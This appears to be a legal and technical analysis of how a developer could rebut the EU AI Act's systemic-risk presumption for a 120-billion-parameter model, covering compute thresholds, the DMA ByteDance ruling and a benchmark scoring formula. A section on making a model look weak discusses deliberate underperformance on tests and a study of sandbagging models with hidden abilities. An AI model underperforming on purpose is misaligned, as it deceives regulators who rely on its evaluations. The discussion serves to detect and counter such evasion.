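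But individual rebuttals are a poor remedy for a compute threshold that is wrong for most of the models it captures. Article 52(2) lets a model avoid classification "exceptionally", yet if only 10 or 20 of some 70 models are among the most advanced, most of them should avoid it. The developers of the other models would each have to prove much the same thing with their own evidence, and the Commission would have to decide each case. A higher threshold would exempt all those models at once and give developers more certainty, because they can predict a model's compute more easily than its rank.

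The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If the law captures a harmless model, its developer pays for evaluations, security and incident reporting that bring little benefit. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold that is too low could particularly affect smaller developers and research institutions. Such a threshold could also make the public less safe, because officials who examine a mediocre model have less time for a dangerous one. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. With the 165 models projected for the end of 2028, the same number of staff would have four or five models each.

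If the law misses a dangerous model, the harm could be far greater and impossible to undo. The mistake is also harder to notice, because the developer doesn't have to notify anyone and has little reason to volunteer. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to find out that the model is dangerous. No plausible compute threshold would catch every dangerous model. ESM3, the family of protein models that Qureshi and colleagues consider a systemic risk, used only about 10^24 FLOP.

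The experts who wanted both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism had the better position. A higher threshold can exempt the many models that are clearly behind, and rebuttals can cover those that used a lot of compute but turned out weak. The Commission should err on the low side, since developers will contest a threshold that is too low but not one that is too high. That favours around 5 × 10^25 over 10^26 for now, followed by regular reviews. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, with projections published in advance so that a change does not surprise developers during a training run.

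Either number would free the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model from having to notify at all.

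## How strong the developer's case must be

While the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model has to notify the Commission and can avoid the systemic-risk classification only by convincing it that the model is an exception. How hard that is depends on who has to prove this (the burden of proof) and how convincing the proof has to be (the standard of proof).

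The developer bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is much less clear. Suppose the Commission reads the developer's evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer wins if it only has to show that this is more likely than not, but it may well lose under a higher standard. If it only had to raise a doubt, much weaker evidence would be enough.

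Courts don't express the standard of proof as a percentage, and EU law has no single standard for every field. In a merger case, for example, an Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice non-binding opinions, thought the Commission's economic predictions should meet a test of "balance of probabilities" or "plausibility", according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice to rule on concept of significant impediment*.

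### What Article 52 requires

Article 52(2) lets a provider present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments to demonstrate that, "exceptionally", its model poses no systemic risk. "Exceptionally" may mean only that lawmakers expected few models to qualify, or it may mean that the Commission should be hard to convince. It can't sensibly be a quota, since a developer with good evidence shouldn't lose just because many others have it too.

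"Sufficiently substantiated" concerns the evidence behind an argument. A developer that calls its own model mediocre has made an argument, but hasn't substantiated it until it adds test results or other evidence the Commission can check. The Act does not specify how much evidence is sufficient.

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. The more natural reading is that arguments are sufficiently substantiated only if they demonstrate the absence of risk, because Article 52(2) describes them as serving "to demonstrate" it. A developer with solid evidence that falls just short of this could instead rely on the literal wording, under which the Commission must reject arguments only when both conditions are met, and argue that the Commission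 has to accept its case. Demonstrating the absence of risk takes more than casting doubt on its presence, but the Act doesn't specify whether it takes more than showing that the absence is probable.

### The stricter test in the Guidelines

If a developer claims that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the European Commission assesses whether the developer has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This test comes from paragraph 37 of the Guidelines and does not appear in Article 52. The Guidelines apply it only to the claim about capabilities, so a developer that concedes those capabilities but denies the systemic risk has only the wording of Article 52 for guidance.

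The "manifestly" test comes from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that businesses rely on to reach their customers. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain thresholds, but lets the company argue that it is an exception. The Guidelines' sentence on the burden of proof also closely follows recital 23 of the DMA.

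The table compares Article 3(5) with Article 52. It takes Article 3(5) as set out in *Bytedance v Commission* by the General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, and Article 52 from the European Commission's consolidated text.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Users, and turnover or market value | Training compute |
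| When the company must argue | With its notification | With its notification |
| Required arguments | "Sufficiently substantiated" | "Sufficiently substantiated" |
| Source of the exception | Circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| Reason to reject | Arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question | Arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider could not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk |
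| Response to weak arguments | The Commission may reject them | The Commission must reject them |
| Response to strong arguments | The Commission may open a market investigation | No investigation stage |

The last row matters most. Under the DMA, a company whose arguments meet the "manifestly" standard can have a fuller investigation. Microsoft's Edge browser avoided gatekeeper status after one, and its rival Opera failed to overturn that result in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). Under the AI Act, the Commission decides on the developer's arguments without a second stage.

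That can hurt a developer whose case is promising but incomplete, because the Commission may reject it without looking further. It can also help, because paragraph 37 mentions no further test. A developer that manifestly calls the presumption into question should therefore win outright, whereas a platform company would only get an investigation. The word "manifestly" makes the Guidelines stricter than Article 52, but they are arguably also more lenient, because calling a presumption into question takes less than demonstrating that it is wrong, as Article 52 requires.

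### Whether guidelines can add a test

A developer that fails the "manifestly" test could argue in court that the Commission had no power to apply it. The Commission accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 52 uses the DMA's "exceptionally" and "sufficiently substantiated" but leaves out "manifestly" and the investigation that gives that word its purpose. The General Court stressed that the legislature had set the DMA's standard of proof. By that reasoning, the Commission can hardly raise the standard that the legislature set in the AI Act.

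The Commission's best answer is that it has added nothing. The DMA treats arguments as insufficiently substantiated "because they do not manifestly call into question" the presumption, so lawmakers who later reused "sufficiently substantiated" in the AI Act may have meant the same thing. A presumption would also be of little use if any doubt could defeat it, since nearly every developer can find some test on which its model trails other models. The Commission has to apply some standard, and publishing it at least lets developers prepare.

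The developer has the better argument on the text, because "manifestly" is a strong word to read into a provision that omits it. But the choice of test may decide few cases, since the outcome would be the same under either test if the developer's evidence were thin or overwhelming. The choice matters when a developer has shown that its model is probably behind the leaders but has not made this obvious. If the Commission rejected such a case only because the error in the presumption was not "manifest", its decision would be vulnerable in court.

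### TikTok's challenge to its gatekeeper status

The most detailed guide to the "manifestly" test is the case brought by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The law presumes a significant impact if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and has either an EU turnover of at least EUR 7.5 billion in each of three years or a market value of at least EUR 75 billion. It presumes an important gateway if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and an entrenched and durable position if the service has met those user thresholds for three years.

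ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 but argued that it should not be designated a gatekeeper. Its EU turnover was below the turnover threshold, but its market value was well above EUR 75 billion, and TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments and designated it on 5 September 2023, without opening a market investigation.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sued in November. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* explains that the General Court agreed to fast-track the case partly because it raised new legal issues and partly because of the harm that ByteDance alleged to its business. But the court refused interim measures on 9 February 2024, so ByteDance remained a gatekeeper while it waited for the judgment. The court rejected all of ByteDance's grounds on 17 July 2024.

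### How the General Court read "manifestly"

The General Court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" require a company to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. It rejected ByteDance's argument that doubts, or prima facie evidence (evidence that looks sufficient until someone answers it), should be enough to trigger an investigation. The court also held that the Commission could not demand evidence that conclusively rebuts the presumption. The Commission had at one point asked for "convincing" evidence, but the court examined how it had weighed the arguments and found that it had not applied a stricter standard than the DMA allows.

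The court allowed companies to use evidence other than figures, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions. Recital 23 rules out arguments about market definition or efficiencies. For the presumption of a durable position, the recital mentions only the number of years in which the service met the thresholds, but the court pointed out that nobody could ever rebut that presumption if no other evidence counted.

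One reason ByteDance's arguments failed was a lack of evidence. The company claimed that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services to tie users to TikTok, but it offered little beyond the assertion. The court accepted that a company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but describing its own services and how they fit together was not such a step, since ByteDance knew them best. Even without an ecosystem, TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years.

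ByteDance's figures on multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once, were more substantial. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, which ByteDance took as proof that TikTok did not lock users in. But for every network in its data, more than 65% of users also used two others. If that were enough to rebut the presumption, virtually no social network could be a gatekeeper. The figures also left out how much time people spent on each service.

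Some of ByteDance's evidence was true but proved too little. The company owed most of its market value to its Chinese business and earned less than 5% of its revenue from TikTok in the EU, but it could spend money made in China on expanding in Europe. Its data on how businesses used TikTok covered only formally registered businesses, a small share of the total. Some users and advertisers had left, but at least as many had joined. Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short videos, but both are gatekeepers, and the DMA is meant above all to help companies that are not gatekeepers compete. The court also saw no contradiction in a challenger becoming a gatekeeper.

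ByteDance also argued that designation would burden a challenger with compliance costs and so defeat the DMA's purpose. The court held that the Commission could disregard this argument because it did not address any of the presumptions. ByteDance then produced a new calculation in court, in which TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider it because the company should have submitted those figures with its notification.

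The Commission wrongly dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover and its advertising evidence as irrelevant. It also infringed the company's right to be heard by concluding that ByteDance did have an ecosystem, including the video editor CapCut, without first letting it respond. These errors did not change the result, because the court found that the Commission's other reasons were enough to support its decision. Meta, by contrast, partly won its own case in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

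### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case (C-627/24 P) on 12 May 2026. According to Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe's top court it isn't Big Tech royalty*, the company complained that the lower court had in effect made it disprove TikTok's dominance, when it should only have had to show that a deeper investigation was justified.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act contains two tests, a demanding one for escaping designation and an easier one for getting an investigation. The Commission replied that there is only one test, and the judges asked whether two tests would lead to the same result anyway. This matters for the AI Act because the Guidelines take the word "manifestly" from the part of Article 3(5) about investigations. If ByteDance is right,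 the Guidelines have adopted the easier test.

Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed dismissing the appeal in his opinion of 15 October 2026. Biondi called it "unfortunate" that the General Court had used the word "exceptionally", but he kept its standard and added that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". This is demanding but falls short of requiring certainty.

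Biondi's reading favours companies in one respect. Although Article 3(5) provides that the Commission "may" open an investigation, he concluded that it must if the arguments pass the test. An AI developer could argue by analogy that the Commission must accept a rebuttal that passes.

The standard is not yet well established. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance one. He also points out that in ordinary competition law the authority bears the burden of proof, and companies may present new evidence in court. The Court of Justice does not have to follow Biondi, whom it asked to address only part of the appeal. It had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

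### What carries over to AI models

Even a final ruling on the DMA would not settle what the AI Act requires. In ByteDance's case, the General Court refused to apply competition and state-aid precedents on new evidence because the DMA is a different legal framework. An AI developer could object to DMA precedents on the same ground. But the court's reasoning about the DMA will probably also apply to the AI Act where the two laws share wording or where the court relied on general principles.

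Above all, a developer needs evidence. It knows its model better than anyone else does, so a bare statement that the model trails the leaders will fail. Partial figures are risky too. Results from coding tests alone cover only a small part of a general-purpose model's abilities, just as ByteDance's data covered only a small part of TikTok's business users. Pointing to a weakness that all leading models share, such as a tendency to make up facts, would not help a developer, just as multi-homing did not help ByteDance. Complaints about compliance costs would not help either, because they have no bearing on what the model can do.

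An AI developer is in a better position than TikTok was on size and growth, where the judgment depends on market facts. A platform half the size of Facebook can still be an important gateway, but an AI developer should win if it shows that its model is clearly behind the leaders. TikTok's growth also undermined several of its arguments, whereas a finished model tends to fall behind its rivals.

The developer can also offer more direct evidence. No test measures whether a platform is an important gateway, so the court relied heavily on user numbers, which had also triggered the presumption. Training compute is only an input to a model's capabilities, and the developer can test those capabilities directly. If a broad range of results put the 120-billion-parameter model far behind the leading models, that should meet even the "high degree of plausibility" standard. TikTok also had almost three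 times the required number of users, a fact the judges cited repeatedly, whereas this model is only just over the compute threshold.

The ByteDance judgment could hurt AI developers most on timing. Article 52(2), like the DMA, requires developers to submit their arguments with the notification. ByteDance already had its users when it notified, but a developer that notifies before training has only forecasts. These are rarely as convincing as test results, and a court may refuse to consider results submitted later. The developer's best response is that nobody has to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, and testing a model that does not exist yet would surely be such a step.

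## What evidence could show that a model is an exception

A developer that claims its model is less capable than the leading models can support this with benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run it on several models and compare the results. For an unfinished model, the European Commission accepts forecasts under paragraph 35 of the Guidelines, for example from "scaling analyses", which extrapolate from the results of smaller models.

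The table lists the other information that the Commission advises developers to include, and why each item bears on capabilities.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A better design gets more ability out of the same compute |
| Number of parameters and training examples | Together they largely determine the compute, so officials can check the FLOP figure |
| Data curation and processing | Better data makes a stronger model, and filtering can remove a skill |
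| Training techniques | Extra training in step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve mathematics and programming |
| Input and output modalities | A model that handles only text can do fewer tasks than one that also handles images and sound |
| Expected tool use | A model that can search the web or run code can solve problems it would otherwise fail |
| Expected context length | A model that can take in more text at once can do longer tasks |

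A dated design or a small dataset is circumstantial evidence that a model is weak, but only tests can show that it fails at tasks the leading models can do.

### A formula for comparing models

Test results don't settle the matter by themselves either, because a model can outperform a leading model on one benchmark and trail it on another. The results still have to be combined and a threshold set. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a way to do both in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, which they wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The proposal is not the Commission's test, and they leave open whether it would be suitable for classifying models under the Act.

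The method starts from a table of models and their benchmark scores. For a demonstration in February 2025, the three experts ran 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from 14 academic subjects, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes it.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
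- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels of competition mathematics.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

They would add two tests for AI agents, SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering), both shortened to keep the cost down. As a rule of thumb, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

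The next step is principal component analysis, a statistical technique for condensing many measurements into a few. The analyst puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average result on each one and dividing by the spread. The analyst then calculates which weighting of the four tests separates the models most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this weighting mostly captures general ability. In the demonstration it accounted for 69% of the variation between models. For a new model, the calculation boils down to one line:

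Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

M, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions (0.68 for 68%). The constant at the end sets the average of the 33 models to zero, and a perfect model would score 4.90. The four tests count almost equally on the common scale, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that is close to a plain average.

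The formula only ranks models, so the regulator sets the threshold by choosing a reference model that it considers borderline. The illustration uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, so any model that reached 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities.

Weak models wouldn't have to take every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt without further testing. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with thresholds of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed this stage would need the remaining tests and the overall score. The percentages are illustrative, and the proposal doesn't make clear whether a model must miss both of the later thresholds or just one to be exempt. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, missed the GPQA-diamond threshold but narrowly reached the one for MATH-level-5.

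### A worked example

Suppose the 120-billion-parameter model is finished and its developer reports 68% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 82% on HumanEval. These results are invented, and a real model trained in late 2026 would probably do better. They are just high enough that the model has to go through all the stages:

2.60 × 0.68 + 3.27 × 0.42 + 2.30 × 0.50 + 1.98 × 0.82 − 5.25 ≈ 0.67

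That is below 0.99, so the model would not have high-impact capabilities. If the regulator then tested the same model and got 72%, 50%, 60% and 88%, the score would rise to about 1.38, which is above the threshold. The table compares both results with some of the real ones from the demonstration.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.79 |
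| Invented model, regulator's test | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Invented model, developer's test | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −2.66 |

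The table shows why a developer might want a test like this. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but scored below GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5-72B used less than the threshold and scored above GPT-4o.

The developer's margin is smaller than it looks. The four weights add up to 10.15, so a gain of just over 3 percentage points on every test would lift the model from 0.67 to the bar. A gain of 10 points on GPQA-diamond alone would do the same. A case that rests on such a small gap would be unlikely to meet the Commission's "manifestly" standard.

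Whoever runs the tests has to treat both models alike, so the regulator should also retest GPT-4o before relying on its own higher figure. If better testing raised GPT-4o's results by as many points as it raised the invented model's, the bar would move from 0.99 to about 1.71, and the invented model would be below it again.

### How far to trust the formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test whether the ranking was stable. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When they left out one benchmark at a time, tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, so only about 4% of all pairs of models changed order. When they calculated the weights from just 3 of the 33 models, tau still averaged 0.81.

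That is reassuring about the weights but not about the data, and no weighting can correct a wrong result. DeepSeek-R1 came out near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. With 50% on MMLU-Pro, it would have been cleared at the first stage. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73% on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o's 48%. That can't be right, and it may be one of the few missing results that the experts filled in statistically. They call the table a proof of concept with "many known failures" and want a real version to be much more rigorous.

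### Forecasting the score before training

A developer that notifies before training has no results to put into the formula, so it has to predict them. It can train a few small models with the planned design and data, test them, and extend the trend. Research that the three experts build on found that overall capability rises by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute.

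Suppose the developer's test models score −0.96 with 10^23 FLOP and −0.16 with 10^24 FLOP (again, invented figures). A tenfold increase added 0.80. The planned model will use 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 times as much as the larger test model, or 1.03 tenfold steps. The forecast is therefore

−0.16 + 1.03 × 0.80 ≈ 0.67

If the last step added 1.12 instead of 0.80, the model would reach the bar. The developer can't estimate how likely that is from two points, and even a longer series may not help much, because the trend can change beyond the range of the test models. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves describe predicting capabilities from scaling laws as "still elusive". Text prediction improves fairly smoothly with compute, but a model may fail a difficult test for a long time and then improve quickly.

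The developer may also change its methods before the model is finished, for instance by adding reasoning training at the end, and this can make a prediction inaccurate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models from one half-year to estimate the abilities of those released in the next. Its method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, because the older models it was calibrated on didn't work in the same way.

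A forecast is therefore most useful if it comes with a range, the results of the smaller models and a list of the developer's assumptions about later training. If the top of the range is still far below the leading models, the uncertainty matters little. The 120-billion-parameter model's forecast of 0.67 against a bar of 0.99 does not meet that condition.

### When the reference model changes

GPT-4o was already a low bar in 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July of that year OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79. If that were the bar, the hypothetical model would escape the classification on either the developer's result (0.67) or the regulator's (1.38), so nobody would need to argue about which was right. On the regulator's figures, the model would have to score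 about 14 percentage points higher on every test to reach that bar.

The three experts recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The new threshold should separate the weakest model in the leading group from the strongest one outside it. This fits the Act's relative standard. But whenever the regulator replaces a benchmark, it also has to recalculate the formula, and developers can't compare their old scores with the new threshold.

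By 2026, a GPT-4o threshold would catch models that are plainly not among the leaders. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, reports that Sarvam-105B scored 81.7% on MMLU-Pro and 78.7% on GPQA-diamond, the best results of any Indian model on both tests. Sarvam-105B would need to average only 36% on the other two benchmarks to reach 0.99, yet it was about 15 points behind the leader on GPQA-diamond.

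### Benchmarks that have become too easy

Several of the proposed benchmarks have become less useful since February 2025. The same survey found top scores of 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, by Claude Opus 5, and 94.1% on GPQA-diamond, by GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading developers it covered no longer reported results for MATH-500, a selection of problems from the same collection as MATH-level-5. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, with the best models all scoring too close to the maximum to be distinguished. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the company found that some of the tests reject correct solutions and that results increasingly depend on which software was in a model's training data.

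A model that combined the two top scores from August with perfect results on the other two tests would score about 4.49 out of a possible 4.90, which leaves very little room to rank the leading models.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the uncertainty of that gap to get R. Their index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. When they calculate the uncertainty, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model gets 94% and the fifth gets 90%. They treat the test as if it had 20 questions, so the uncertainty is about 8.6 points, R is 0.47 and the index is 0.80, which they class as high. With all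 400 questions counted, the uncertainty would be 1.9 points and the index about 0.01, which is low.

So the figure of 29 depends a lot on this adjustment. When the researchers counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The finding that older and smaller benchmarks are more saturated is more reliable than the exact number.

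Saturation is also less of a problem for a rebuttal than for a ranking, because the developer only has to show that its model is behind all the leading models, not which of them is best. An easy test can show this very well, for example if every leading model scores over 90% and the developer's model scores 68%. But a high score on an easy test doesn't show whether a model is among the leaders. Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scored only 11.2% with tools, against 46.0% for Inkling, a model of comparable size.

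A related problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data, so that a model may remember answers instead of working them out. Contamination usually makes a model look stronger than it is, which hurts a developer that wants to show weakness. But if the leaders' results are contaminated and the developer's are not, the comparison exaggerates the gap between them. Testing every model on fresh questions solves both problems. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of LiveBench, whose creators update it every month with recent problems. Keeping questions secret may not be enough, since Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though their sample included only four private ones.

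A model's written work can provide information that its score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gave AI judges only tasks that the models had solved correctly, so the scores could not distinguish the models. The judges compared how two models had approached the same task. The paper used these comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the error of a simple baseline. The baseline was undemanding, since it assumed that every new model had the average ability of the previous half-year's models. In mathematics and science, the predictions still failed to beat it in four of ten periods.

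This can support other evidence but not replace it. The judges did much worse in coding, cybersecurity and science when they couldn't see the models' reasoning. A developer can hand over its own model's reasoning in full, but many rivals hide theirs.

### Making a model look weak

Benchmarks were developed among companies that wanted high scores, but a developer contesting its classification wants low ones. It could train the model to do badly on the relevant tests, or it could test an unaltered model badly, for example with poor prompts, no tools or too little room to reason. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". DeepSeek-R1's score of −2.66 shows how much poor elicitation can lower a result, even unintentionally.

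Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical analysis and whistleblowers could expose those that do.
- The regulator lays down how to run each test. For GPQA-diamond, for example, the model would reason step by step, see no worked examples beforehand and take the whole test three times.
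- In tests of AI agents, the model gets at least a command line, a way to run Python code and an editing tool.
- The regulator can keep some questions hidden to check for manipulation.
- If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the developer claimed to use, the regulator's results count.

The experts also rely on reputation, because customers will think less of a model with poor scores, but this works only if customers see the scores. A developer could send the Commission weak results in confidence and advertise better ones a few months later. The Commission can at least compare the two sets of results, and a developer that plans to advertise its model as better than the leading ones should not expect its rebuttal to stand.

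The rule about the regulator's results is too narrow if it covers only results from "the same methods". The Act's definition concerns the capabilities a model has, not its score under one procedure. If better prompts bring out an ability, the model already had it. The regulator should be able to rely on that result, as long as it gives the reference model the same help.

A model may also perform below its ability without its developer intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team of researchers fine-tuned five models, some of which then underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training on even a single correct demonstration of the task reliably recovered the hidden abilities, while prompting did not. But the same training sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so a higher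 score after training doesn't prove that a model had a hidden ability.

That ambiguity seriously weakens any accusation that a developer cheated, but it matters less for classification. If one example is enough to bring a model up to the level of the leading models, the Commission has good reason to treat it as one of them, whatever the explanation.

### Gains after the test

Even an honest result can go out of date, because a developer may fine-tune its model after release or connect it to new tools. If the developer publishes the model, others can do the same. The gains can be large, as in the school-mathematics experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, and the invented model would need to gain only 3 points per test to reach the GPT-4o bar.

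The developer should test the model with the tools it expects customers to use, and try some inexpensive fine-tuning. If the model still performs well below the most capable models, its claim that the model is an exception is much stronger. If the model improves substantially later, the developer will have to notify the Commission again, because an acceptance applies only as long as the facts it was based on remain true.

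### A dangerous skill behind an average score

An overall score lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. If the invented model got 32% instead of 42% on GPQA-diamond, which tests science, and 98.5% instead of 82% on HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks, its overall score would still be about 0.67. The formula also leaves out the 31% of the variation that general ability doesn't explain, and none of the four benchmarks tests hacking, manipulation or help with weapons.

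Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that a set of tests is only as general as its benchmarks, and that coding tests, for instance, reveal little about biology. The Act doesn't specify whether a model must match the leading models at most things or whether matching them in one important field is enough. It is therefore unclear how the Act would treat a model that trails them overall but equals them at breaking into computers. A developer should report the results for each field separately, because reporting only the average invites suspicion that it is hiding something.

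### Evidence that a capable model poses no systemic risk

A developer that accepts that its model is one of the most advanced needs evidence about harm, which general benchmarks don't provide. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, proposes a "dual-trigger" system that considers both general capabilities and harmful tendencies. Every model would first take inexpensive general tests and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well on the general tests, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine would go on to detailed safety tests.

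Vanschoren mainly wants to catch models that are weaker than the leaders but still dangerous, so the proposal would probably bring more models under scrutiny than it would release. It would also weaken any argument by developers that a model with modest general scores must be safe. For a leading model, safety tests could in principle support an exception, but they aren't ready for that use. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. A survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow topic or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

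Many safety benchmarks also measure safeguards, and the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument. AILuminate, for example, tests how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal material, so a good result mostly shows that the model refuses. The developer would do better to test a version with the refusals removed. If that version can't help with a cyberattack or a weapon either, the result is evidence that the model lacks those abilities.

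A developer could also use an uplift study, in which researchers give one group the new model and another group an older model or just a search engine, then compare how well they do on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. This suits Hacker and colleagues' reading, which is based on how much a model adds to the danger from weaker ones. If both groups do equally well, the new model adds little. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, so the developer should also report the smallest difference the study could have detected.

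The same goes for tests in which nothing bad happens. Suppose a model gives useful help in none of 300 attempts to misuse it. A model that helped 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. The test therefore rules out rates much above 1% but not rates below it, and at 1%, 10,000 attempts a year would succeed about 100 times. Attackers may also find approaches that the testers didn't think of, which is why Vanschoren wants human experts to probe models in addition to running fixed benchmarks.

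This evidence has to cover every systemic risk the model might pose. With today's tests, it is hard to imagine a developer making a convincing case for a leading general-purpose model in all four areas of the Code of Practice.

### Counting users

Systemic risk can also come from a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It focuses mostly on bias. A slight political slant hardly matters in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model. The model doesn't have to be among the most advanced to have this effect. The researchers don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe its harms are almost certainly happening already.

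Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report each month how many people sent a model more than a minimum number of requests. For services without registration, companies would count IP addresses instead. A developer can't see from its own records how many people use the model through its customers' products. If it has 3,000 such customers and one of them runs a chat app with 2 million users, the developer would count only 3,000 users. The proposal would therefore have the company behind the app report its users too.

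They reject public indicators such as downloads, which are a poor measure of how many people use a model, let alone how many in the EU. Surveys don't work well either, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. This is difficult for developers that publish their models, since they may have no better figures.

The researchers suggest, as a rough guide, that reach might become relevant to systemic risk at millions of users. Annex XIII sets a much lower figure for designation, presuming a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users. A developer can cite low user numbers to answer the claim that its model has a large impact through reach, but not the claim that the model could cause serious harm. Before launch, the developer can only estimate those numbers.

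### What a credible submission would contain

For the claim that a model is not among the most advanced, a credible submission would contain:

- a list of the models the developer regards as the most advanced, with reasons, and results for them from the same tests under the same conditions
- results from a broad set of benchmarks that the developer chose before it saw the scores, including some recent questions and some tasks for AI agents
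- every result, including those on which the model does well, broken down by field
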